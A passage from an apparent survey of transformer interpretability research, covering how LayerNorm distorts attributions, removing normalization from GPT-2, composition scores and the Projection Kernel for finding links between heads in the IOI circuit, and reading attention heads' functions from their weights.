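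Attention scores contain two such divisions. With offsets left out and the learned scales folded in, the score is

x_q^T W_QK x_k / (σ_q σ_k √d_head)

The query's σ_q is the same for every source, so it affects how concentrated the attention is but not how the sources rank. Each source has its own σ_k, which can change the ranking. For example, if two sources have scores of 6 and 5 before normalization and standard deviations of 3 and 1, their normalized scores are 2 and 5 (with σ_q = 1).

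The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so a component can affect a logit that it doesn't write to. Suppose one head writes (3, 0) and the rest of the model writes (0, 4), so the final vector is (3, 4). For simplicity, suppose also that the divisor is the vector's length, 5, and that the divided coordinates, 0.6 and 0.8, are the logits of two tokens. Without the head, the vector is (0, 4), its length is 4, and the logits are 0 and 1. The head therefore lowers the second logit by 0.2, although it writes nothing in that direction. A calculation that kept the divisor at 5 would show no effect on that logit.

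*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) measured the error from holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed in GPT-2 small. It calculated each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the divisor fixed, then compared this with the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output and normalizing again. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the real effect. Interpretability work often fixes the divisor, so this error could affect many published attributions.

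### Removing normalization from trained models

Since the division can't be folded into the weights, some researchers have removed it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed it from GPT-2 small by training the model further on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, which made normalization a linear map that can be folded into the weights.

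Replacing every σ with a constant at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they replaced σ in stages, with further training in between. They started with the inputs to the MLP layers, then the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the unembedding. They also penalized the model when σ varied between positions, which reduced the error from using a constant.

The table compares average losses on a filtered set of texts whose tokens all appear in the fine-tuning data. The middle column is for models that had the same amount of extra training but kept normalization.

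| Model | Original | Extra training, with normalization | Normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The edited models performed slightly worse, even with longer training, and they were overconfident. On the unfiltered texts, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 to 130 after the removal, although the median barely changed. A very small number of sequences caused the increase, presumably ones with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data. One reason to read weights is to learn what a model does on untested inputs, and the removal had its worst effects on inputs of that kind.

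In GPT-2 small without normalization, the 49% error in the heads' contributions fell to exactly zero because the map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, had about the same errors with and without normalization when Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 IOI prompts. They infer that the transformer's other non-linear parts cause most of those errors.

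Their results also show that ignoring normalization can mislead someone who reads weights. Three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium have large output weights but change all the logits by nearly the same amount. Judging by W_U W_out, they should do almost nothing, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Yet when Baroni and colleagues replaced any one of these neurons' activations with its average, the original model's loss rose, while the version without normalization was unaffected. Such neurons adjust the model's confidence by changing the final normalization's divisor, which scales all the logits together.

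An edited model is therefore an imperfect substitute for the original. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual vector at the first position normally grows to several times the length of the others, but after the removal it didn't. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token also fell from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the edited models to draw conclusions about the originals.

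In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) removed normalization specifically to analyze the weights. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in hidden tokens and can use the tokens on both sides of each one. Their models had only attention layers, each with 16 heads of width 32. After training, they replaced σ with a constant, folded the resulting linear maps into the weights, and briefly trained the models again.

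The change left the two-layer models' overall performance almost the same, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 117.5 before and 117.2 after. Induction, the behavior under study, changed somewhat. Catruna and Radoi measured it by how much a repeated sequence raised the log probability of a hidden token. The average gain fell from 4.13 to 3.67 in the two-layer models and rose from 4.47 to 4.64 in the three-layer models.

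Once normalization is removed, an induction head's attention score splits exactly into terms for each pair of earlier components. A hidden position always has the embedding of the mask token, which doesn't help find the answer. The query therefore has to come from first-layer heads that attend to the previous or next token, and the key at the matching position comes from the same heads. The term in which one of these heads supplies both the query and the key added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, while every other term stayed below 2.4. Unlike standard induction heads, these use Q-composition as well as K-composition.

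This split still required running the models, because the outputs of the first-layer heads depend on the text, but the OV circuit came from the weights alone. In a random sample of 26 tokens, one representative induction head usually raised the logit of the token it attended to. Across the full vocabulary, though, it raised that token's logit more than any other for only about one token in five. Catruna and Radoi leave open whether the same mechanisms exist in the original models with normalization, or in larger ones with MLP layers.

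## Do composition scores find real connections between heads in GPT-2 and similar models?

Elhage and colleagues used composition scores to find the induction heads in a two-layer model. To test the scores on a complete language model, researchers need to know from other evidence which of its heads work together. They usually use GPT-2 small, because Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out in 2022 how it performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

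### The IOI circuit as an answer key

The sensible next word after "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" is "Mary", not "John". *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) describes how the circuit avoids "John". A duplicate-token head attends from the second "John" to the first and records that the name is repeated. Inhibition heads read this record and write a signal that changes the queries of the mover heads at the final "to". Mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, and the signal makes them attend less to the first "John", so they copy "Mary".

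Merullo and colleagues chose one known link for each kind of composition. In a label such as 7.9, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Earlier head | Later head | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 7.9 (inhibition) | V |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (inhibition) | 9.9 (mover) | Q |
| 4.11 (previous-token) | 5.5 (induction) | K |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit using path patching, an intervention that changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other routes alone. This evidence doesn't depend on composition scores, so it can be used to check them. If the scores work, pairs of heads in the circuit should score higher than arbitrary pairs.

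Composition scores did not reliably find real connections between heads. Merullo and colleagues describe the ordinary scores in GPT-2 small as largely noisy and uninterpretable, and pairs of heads known to be connected often scored no higher than random pairs. They also cite *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that the scores are extremely noisy in larger models. That study adds little support, because its models had only two attention layers and no MLP layers, and they learned to match images to labels in short synthetic sequences. It identified previous-token heads from their attention patterns and tested their links by ablation.

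Its results do suggest some caution about treating the IOI circuit as ground truth, though. The strongest induction head, one of eight heads in the second layer, solved the task with about 98% accuracy when the experimenters switched off the other seven. Accuracy also stayed at about 98% when they switched off only that head, because the weaker induction heads together made up for it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect. The connections were redundant too, with three previous-token heads feeding the induction heads many-to-many. Intervening on one head or connection can therefore miss a connection that the model uses, so a high-scoring pair outside the IOI circuit isn't necessarily a false positive.

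### How a strong direction can mask a connection

The score compares two whole matrices, while a connection may use only a small part of each. A singular value decomposition shows how this affects the score. It writes a head's OV matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

W_OV = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

Each component reads the input along one direction v_i, multiplies that value by the singular value s_i, and writes the result along one direction u_i. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. A head of width 64 has at most 64 components.

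Suppose an earlier head has just two components, with singular values of 10 and 1. A later head reads only along u_2, the direction that the weaker component writes to, and its matrix has norm 1. The strong component then contributes nothing to the product of the two matrices, and the weak one contributes 1. The norm of W_OV is √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05, so the composition score is

1 / (10.05 × 1) ≈ 0.10

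The weak component alone has norm 1, so its score is 1/(1 × 1) = 1. Everything the later head reads comes from this component, but the score for the whole head doesn't show this.

A score of 0.10 can also come from a slight overlap with the strong component. Suppose a different later head reads nothing from u_2 and instead reads a direction about 84 degrees from u_1, so that their cosine is 0.1. The product again has norm 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the score is about 0.10. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a later head that reads one of the earlier head's signals perfectly from one that barely overlaps with a signal.

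In general, the square of a head's score is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by the squares of their singular values. In the first case, the average is (100 × 0 + 1 × 1)/101 ≈ 0.0099, so the score is about 0.10. If a head has 64 components, a connection through just one with a modest singular value can easily barely raise the score.

### Scoring one component at a time

Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each component of a head separately. They number components from zero in order of size, so 8.6.2 is the third-largest component of head 8.6. Its score with the mover head 9.9 was about five standard deviations above the mean for the 64 components of head 8.6. If the 64 scores were random draws from one normal distribution, the largest would typically be two to three standard deviations above the mean. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one component that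 scored far above the rest. For V-composition, the duplicate-token head 3.0 had two such components, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2.

K-composition was the exception, because no component of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its scores with the induction head 5.5, even though composition scores first revealed this kind of link in small models.

A likely reason is that some links carry more information than others. An inhibition head may need to send the mover head little more than whether to avoid the first name or the second, and one direction is enough for that. A previous-token head has to send which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many directions. If a link used all 64 directions of both heads equally, each component would score 0.125, the same as the whole head, and splitting the head would reveal nothing new.

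To test whether the high-scoring components mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted them one at a time by setting a singular value to zero and rebuilding the head's value and output matrices. They then ran the edited model on IOI prompts and measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. The score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and −1 if it all goes to the repeated one. Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

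These effects are modest, but each edit changed only one of 64 components in one of four inhibition heads. In a more revealing experiment, the researchers kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the components with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they kept the largest component of each head. The components that wrote most strongly were therefore almost useless for this task, like the strong component in the worked example.

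The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a multiple of the direction that one component writes to. This bypasses the head's attention, so the names in the prompt can't affect what it writes. On 200 IOI prompts, scaling the direction for component 8.10.1 one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made the head avoid the second. Directions from random heads and from other components didn't have this effect. The signal therefore represents a position in the list of names and works for any pair of names.

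A change in attention may not change the model's answer, so Merullo and colleagues also swapped the inhibition components' values between minimally different prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' logits and reversed the model's choice in 35% of cases. A direction that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had optimized for this task removed 111.5% of the gap, so the wrong name's logit was higher on average, and reversed the choice in 45.1% of cases.

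These components also affected performance on a different task. The model read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time with three objects. Setting three inhibition components to values chosen for the position of the correct answer raised this to 86%. This is good evidence that the components influence what the model retrieves from its context, though it isn't a practical fix because choosing the values requires knowing the answer.

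### Can the weights reveal the circuit on their own?

Merullo and colleagues also make the stronger claim that component scores reveal almost the full IOI circuit in GPT-2 small without running the model. To support this, they started from component 7.9.6 and computed its scores with the heads in earlier and later layers. Many of the high-scoring heads belonged to the IOI circuit. The same heads were much harder to pick out with whole-head scores.

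This search never runs the model, but it starts with a component of a head that earlier experiments had identified as an inhibition head. GPT-2 small has 144 heads with up to 64 components each, so there are up to 9,216 possible starting points, and nothing in the search favors this one. Merullo and colleagues also judged by eye which heads stood out, and they circled the ones they knew to be in the circuit. They set no threshold, so we can't tell how many heads outside the circuit would have passed one. They acknowledge that their approach relies heavily on previous knowledge of GPT-2 small. The result shows that component scores can help extend a partly known circuit, but not whether anyone could have found the circuit this way without the earlier experiments.

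Merullo and colleagues searched for new connections by looking for every component before layer 9 with a high composition score for the mover head's queries. Component 8.3.0 scored highest, but it is not in the IOI circuit. Deleting it lowered the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01, so it hardly matters for the task the mover head is best known for.

The connection between head 8.3 and the mover head may matter elsewhere. When the researchers ran the model on ordinary web text, head 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. In test sentences such as "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave the noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. But adding a multiple of the 8.3.0 direction to the residual stream raised the mover head's average attention to the word that 8.3 attended to by only three percentage points,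 from 9% to 12%, and the results were inconsistent across examples. The weights identified a promising pair of heads, but the researchers had to run the model to form even a tentative idea of what the pair does.

### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira propose an alternative to the composition score, the Projection Kernel, which removes the influence of singular values by comparing two subspaces. For Q-composition, these are the directions that the earlier head's W_O can write to and the directions that the later head's W_Q reads from. In GPT-2 small, each subspace has 64 dimensions.

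To compute it, find the two directions, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. This is the first principal angle, θ_1. Then find the closest pair among directions perpendicular to the ones already chosen, which gives θ_2, and continue until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is

PK = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + … + cos² θ_64

If the subspaces share 10 perpendicular directions and are otherwise perpendicular to each other, PK is 10. PK reaches its maximum of 64 when the subspaces are identical, and it averages 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 for two random subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream.

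In the worked example, PK separates the two later heads that had the same composition score. One reads u_2, a direction the earlier head can write to, so the only principal angle is zero and PK is 1. For the other, the cosine of the angle is 0.1, so PK is 0.01. PK also has the advantage that, with rotary position encoding, one value holds for every distance between tokens. The rotation happens after W_Q and W_K have read from the residual stream, so it doesn't change which subspaces they read.

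Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both measures for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. Across all pairs, the two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, where a researcher would look for connections, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19.

They then looked at the top 20 links into each of queries, keys and values, 60 in total. Of the model's 144 heads, 36 had a label related to the IOI task, so about 6% of random pairs would have two labeled heads and about 44% would have at least one.

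| Measure | Both heads labeled | At least one labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 30% | 70% |
| Composition score | 5% | 33% |
| Random pair (approximate) | 6% | 44% |

By this test, the composition score did no better than chance. Its results also changed when the researchers applied a standard preprocessing step that simplifies the weights without changing the model's output. Afterwards, none of the composition score's top 60 links joined two labeled heads, and only 15% included one. The Projection Kernel's figures hardly changed (28% and 68%). A measure of how heads are connected shouldn't change when the same network is written with different but equivalent weights.

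For a fuller comparison, the researchers went down each ranking from the top and recorded which heads had appeared. At each point, precision is the share of these heads that have a label, and recall is the share of all labeled heads that have appeared. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the ranking in one number, about 0.25 for a random ranking in GPT-2 small. They repeated this for BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with labels from another study.

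| Model | Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection Kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 |
| | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection Kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 |
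| | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 |

The Projection Kernel had the higher average in all three models, though the averages aren't comparable between models because the share of labeled heads can differ. Some of the gain comes from excluding weights that the composition score includes, rather than from using principal angles. The composition score for a query link multiplies the earlier head's whole OV matrix by the later head's whole QK matrix, so the earlier head's W_V and the later head's W_K also affect it. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried a simpler version that applies the same formula to W_O and W_Q alone. Dropping W_V and W_K accounts for about 30% of the improvement in GPT-2 small (average 0.303), two-thirds in BLOOM (0.224) and half in Qwen2 (0.222).

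The test is also easier to pass than it may sound. A ranking scores well if it puts labeled heads near the top, even without a known connection between the two heads in a pair, so a link between two labeled heads that never interact would count as a success. The researchers also added 12 of the 36 labels themselves, based on attention patterns over repeated random tokens rather than interventions, and dropped some of Wang and colleagues' labels on the same basis.

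Some individual links are more convincing. The Projection Kernel's top 20 links for keys included some from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to induction heads. Splitting heads into components had failed to find this type of connection. The top 20 for queries included links from the inhibition head 8.10 to several mover heads.

The Projection Kernel was weak on value links, where it wasn't the best of the five measures in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, it scored 0.289, while two general measures of similarity between matrices scored 0.409 and 0.428. Only one of the Projection Kernel's top 20 value links joined two labeled heads, and it wasn't the known link from the duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition head 7.9.

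That omission is understandable if the link uses only a couple of directions, as Merullo and colleagues' results suggest. Two otherwise random subspaces that share one direction have an expected PK of about 6.2 instead of 5.3, on a scale that goes up to 64. This difference is easy to miss among trained heads, which overlap for many other reasons. Counting all directions equally makes broad connections easier to find and narrow ones harder, while scoring components separately does the opposite. Someone who doesn't know how much information a link carries has reason to try both.

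### Overlap and use

Even a measure that found every pair of heads with overlapping subspaces would only identify heads that could communicate, because overlap in the weights doesn't guarantee that information passes between them.

In the worked example, the later head reads u_2, and the earlier head writes along u_2 only when the vectors it attends to have a component along v_2. If no text ever produces that component, the score of 1 describes a connection that the model never uses. Yamagiwa and colleagues also point out that the Frobenius norm measures how much a matrix amplifies its inputs on average if they are spread evenly over all directions, but the vectors in a real residual stream are not spread evenly.

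Even if an inhibition head's signal reaches a mover head, it may not change the mover head's attention pattern, because the softmax cancels any change that is the same for all attention scores. The signal matters only if the source positions differ along the direction it is compared with, which depends on the text. Checking this requires running the model on particular inputs and either intervening or breaking down its attention scores.

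A low score doesn't rule out a connection either. Both measures leave out the MLP layers, so they miss any signal that an MLP layer transforms on its way from one head to another. Only an overlap of exactly zero would rule out a direct connection, and trained weights almost never give an exact zero.

These measures can suggest where to look. In the Projection Kernel's diagram of GPT-2 small, head 4.7 was a hub, reading from directions that many earlier heads write to and writing to directions that many later heads read from. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this that the head attends to its own position and passes on what it finds there. When they then ran the model on repeated random tokens, the head gave an average of about 36% of its attention to its own position. This was the sixth-highest figure among the 144 heads, and the five heads above it were all in the first two layers. It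 is unclear whether later heads depend on head 4.7, because the residual stream already carries the same information forward on its own.

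## Can the job of a single head in a language model be read from its weights?

One can also study a head by itself, by expressing its OV and QK matrices in terms of tokens, as in a one-layer model. This is only an approximation in a complete language model, because a head above the first layer doesn't read bare embeddings, and later layers may process its output before it affects the logits. Still, studies from 2022 to 2024 found that many heads' OV tables describe fairly well what the heads write. The weights have been less informative about when a head acts, and most heads seem to have several jobs.

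### Translating weights into words

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar et al., 2022) extended the token tables to all the weights of full-size transformers, mainly GPT-2 medium. It assumed that a residual stream vector at any depth can be compared with the vocabulary as if it had already reached the unembedding. Each MLP neuron then becomes a list of words that activate it and a list of words it promotes, and each head becomes two tables relating vocabulary items.

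Their evidence was mostly indirect. After training GPT-2 further to classify film reviews, they translated the changes in its weights into vocabulary items and got words that people use to judge films. They also compared two copies of the language model BERT, trained from different random starts, and found that each layer's translated weights best matched those of the same-numbered layer in the other copy. They then used the vocabulary to carry weights from a trained review classifier into a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. These results suggest that the translation preserves something meaningful, but they don't test whether any particular table describes what a head does when the model runs.

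Dar and colleagues also split each head into rank-one "subheads", each made from one dimension of the head's values and the matching part of W_O. This split isn't unique, because many pairs of W_V and W_O describe the same head. Later work has favored singular vectors, which mostly avoid this problem. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) translates the singular vectors of OV matrices into tokens, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) compares singular vectors with known features in a toy model. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) takes the top three singular vectors of each head's query, key, value and output matrices. It then runs the model on 5 million tokens of text and generates a description of each vector from the passages that activate it most, so the descriptions don't come from the weights alone.

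### Why some tables start after the first MLP layer

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so its direct path is W_E^T W_E. This product is symmetric, so, leaving normalization aside, it gives "Barack" after "Obama" the same logit as "Obama" after "Barack". It also tends to predict that the current token will repeat. The model needs another way to represent a token, and the first MLP layer seems to provide it.

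McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, removed each token's embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first MLP layer had added its output. The average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so on average the later layers did no worse without the original embedding. McDougall and colleagues therefore used a different table for the OV circuit:

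W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

Here MLP_0(W_E) is the first MLP layer's output for each vocabulary item with the first attention layer switched off. Computing it requires no input text, only one pass through that MLP layer for each item. It leaves out whatever the first attention layer would have added from the surrounding tokens.

### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of table to look for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. A head passes the test for "Monday" if attending to it raises the score for "Tuesday" more than for any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens tested. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. However, the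 test compares only items of the same kind, so a head could pass even if "Monday" raised the score for some unrelated word more than for "Tuesday".

The researchers then studied how the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, represents order. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's outputs and found features that numbers with the same last digit tend to share. The feature for 2, for instance, appears in "2", "32" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

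Edits that lowered the digit mostly failed. This is because attending to an item raises later items in the sequence more than earlier ones, whether or not they come directly after it, as the OV table shows. The last-digit features don't have this bias, so the head must use other information about numbers too. The features also failed to steer days of the week and letters.

### Scoring every head for known relations

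Early studies of this kind looked at one behavior or a few heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored every head in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital or English to French. The models ranged from Phi-2 and GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B. For a list of word pairs (s, t), a head's score in their method, MAPS, is

share of pairs for which t is among the k largest entries in the column for s

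They usually set k to 10, or to 25 for Llama's larger vocabulary, and used the plain embedding rather than the first MLP layer's output. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with random ones. This threshold is low, so a head can count as mapping countries to capitals while failing for 85% of countries.

Elhelo and Geva compared their weight-based scores with what heads do when the model runs. They gave the model prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head promoted at the last word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two measurements was 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when heads could attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when they attended normally. Elhelo and Geva infer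 that some heads switch operations depending on the context.

They also switched off the heads with the highest scores, up to 150 of them in most models, and measured accuracy on questions that need the relation. These are some of the results, with accuracy on control tasks for comparison:

| Relation | All heads | Without its heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, all heads | Control tasks, without its heads |
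|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Copying names | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Removing these heads had far larger effects than removing random heads, which is good evidence that the tables identify heads the model depends on. The effects weren't always specific to the target task, since removing the heads for comparatives also reduced accuracy on the control tasks by about a third.

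A list of relations chosen in advance may miss some of what heads do, so Elhelo and Geva also picked out the tokens whose embeddings W_OV amplifies most, collected the head's strongest outputs for those tokens, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described patterns for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including one operation that extends time periods ("day" to "month", "month" to "year"). In GPT-2 XL, however, the entries selected this way had an average overlap of only 1% with the largest entries in the table, so two people who read the same table in these two ways could describe quite different functions.

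MAPS uses only the OV matrix, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether the head ever attends to that token or from which positions.

### Copy suppression, from output to attention

McDougall and colleagues tried to explain both where one head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, attends and what it writes. Researchers already knew that this head lowers the logit of the right answer in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. McDougall and colleagues found that it has a more general job, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

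The OV table fits this account closely. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entries should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the 10 most negative in its column. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". In ordinary text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the 10 most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

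For attention, the researchers needed a different QK table. The head should respond to the token the model is about to predict, so they used unembedding vectors as queries and the first MLP layer's outputs as keys. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry paired a predicted token with an earlier copy of itself. The match was much weaker when the first MLP layer's outputs were used as both queries and keys, so the head isn't simply comparing similar tokens.

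They then removed everything except copy suppression from the head's direct effect on the logits. They kept output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowers each token's own logit. They compared how far this moved the model's predictions with how far the predictions moved when the head's whole direct effect was replaced by its average. By this measure, copy suppression explained 76.9% of what the head does across ordinary web text.

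This is a strong result for one head, with some qualifications. The figure falls to 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each token. Keeping only the output part or only the attention part of the mechanism also preserved more than 50% of the effect for many other heads, so a high percentage alone doesn't prove copy suppression. The test also kept the head's actual attention values for the tokens it retained, so it didn't test whether the head's weights could predict those values.

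McDougall and colleagues recomputed attention from the account in the QK table, using only how strongly the residual stream pointed along each token's unembedding vector. They recovered 25% of the effect. They raised this to 61% by including related words (such as plurals and capitalized forms) and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Part of the query lay outside the unembedding directions, and they didn't know what it represented. They say they can't explain exactly when, or how much, the head suppresses copying in a given context.

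Later work is consistent with a broad role for this head. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* lists 10.7 and 11.10, the other main copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, among the heads that earlier research linked to factual answers. We would expect this if the competing answer is a word copied from the prompt.

### Why outputs read better than attention

An OV entry has a fixed meaning apart from the effects of the attention weight and the final normalization, while a QK entry means little without the scores of the other sources. An OV reading is also more accurate near the end of the model, where few layers remain to process the output. Head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer, and most of its effect on the loss comes from its direct path to the logits. Elhelo and Geva's descriptions had 62% coverage overall, but 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers. Heads in the lower layers may often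 send later components signals that don't correspond to words.

The first layer has the opposite advantage, because its inputs are known exactly. In GPT-2 each input is a token embedding plus a position vector. For a given query, and treating the normalization divisor as constant, the score for source i is therefore a token term plus a position term. The softmax exponentiates the sum, which turns it into a product:

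A_i = p_i f_i / Σ_j p_j f_j

Here p_i depends only on the position and f_i only on the token. One analysis of GPT-2 small's first layer used this formula to sort its 12 heads. Three attend mainly to the last five tokens, which helps join word fragments, and two attend to copies of the current token. In six others, p_i falls off exponentially over about 50 tokens. The job of the remaining head was unclear. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, Kamoda and colleagues used only the layer's QK matrices to explain how it joins fragments in 2025 work.

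The denominator still depends on the whole text, but for the six long-range heads it varies little. If a head spreads its attention evenly over m tokens whose f values vary independently, the denominator's variance is 1/m of a single token's, so with 50 tokens its standard deviation is about a seventh as large. The analysis therefore replaced the denominator with a typical value for each head. The six heads together then add up a fixed vector for each recent token, giving nearer tokens more weight, much like a bag-of-words classifier.

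This was enough to find MLP neurons that respond to particular kinds of text, such as religious writing or British rather than American English. The predictions roughly matched where these neurons activate, but individual activations were off by about 0.5. The method also needed a sample text to estimate the denominators. The model relies on a statistical regularity of ordinary text that isn't visible in the weights, so even analyzing the first layer requires a little information about the inputs.

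In the middle of a model, neither a head's input nor its output is close to tokens, and token tables can fail completely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. The paper's tool, also called HeadVis, lets users browse a head's attention patterns across many texts and trace which features contributed to them. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's query and key matrices create this preference. Before these matrices are applied, a country and its own cities have slightly similar vectors (an average cosine of 0.17). Afterwards, the country's query points away from those cities' keys (−0.47).

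The same head was hard to understand on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features about Zambia at "a". Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. A table relating "Ivory" to "a" could not predict this, because the relevant information at "a" came from a different word.

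### Heads with several jobs

A test for one function can identify the right head and still miss most of what the head does. Gould and colleagues looked for places in natural text where Pythia's successor head reduced the loss. Predicting the next item in a sequence accounted for 38% of the reduction. The head also completed acronyms, for example by promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and it sometimes copied words or promoted larger numbers. Another 29% of the reduction fit none of these categories.

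A 2024 survey of GPT-2 small suggested that most attention heads have more than one job. For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the concatenated head outputs, before the multiplication by W_O. Each feature has a part for every head, and they used the length of that part to measure how much the head writes the feature. They then examined the top 10 features for each of the 144 heads. In 14 heads all 10 features seemed related, and in another 8 all but one or two did. They concluded that more than 90% of heads do at least two things.

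That figure depends on what counts as a separate job. Head 5.10 was counted as having several because its features responded to unrelated contexts, though the researchers acknowledged that it could also be called a general "context" head. Looking at only 10 features could also miss other jobs in heads that seemed to have one. The researchers confirmed by intervention that head 10.2 had more than one job. It had features for copying numbers and for completing web addresses, and switching it off hurt both tasks clearly more than switching off other heads in its layer.

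HeadVis provides a cleaner example from a newer model, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic researchers had already studied an early head that helps track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors. The description was still incomplete, because the head attends strongly between year tokens only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed.

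For another head, looking at more text instead suggested a broader role. The head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also retrieved other content that the model had marked as relevant, such as which of two speakers comes next. Many of the features involved are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, yet the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behavior, but they have no description of it precise enough to test on every example.

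### Behaviors spread over several heads

The reverse can also happen, with several heads producing a behavior that none of them shows alone. Researchers call this attention superposition. Suppose two heads read the same feature from the tokens they attend to and write along the same output direction, but with opposite signs:

| Source | Attention, head 1 (writes +1) | Attention, head 2 (writes −1) | Combined effect |
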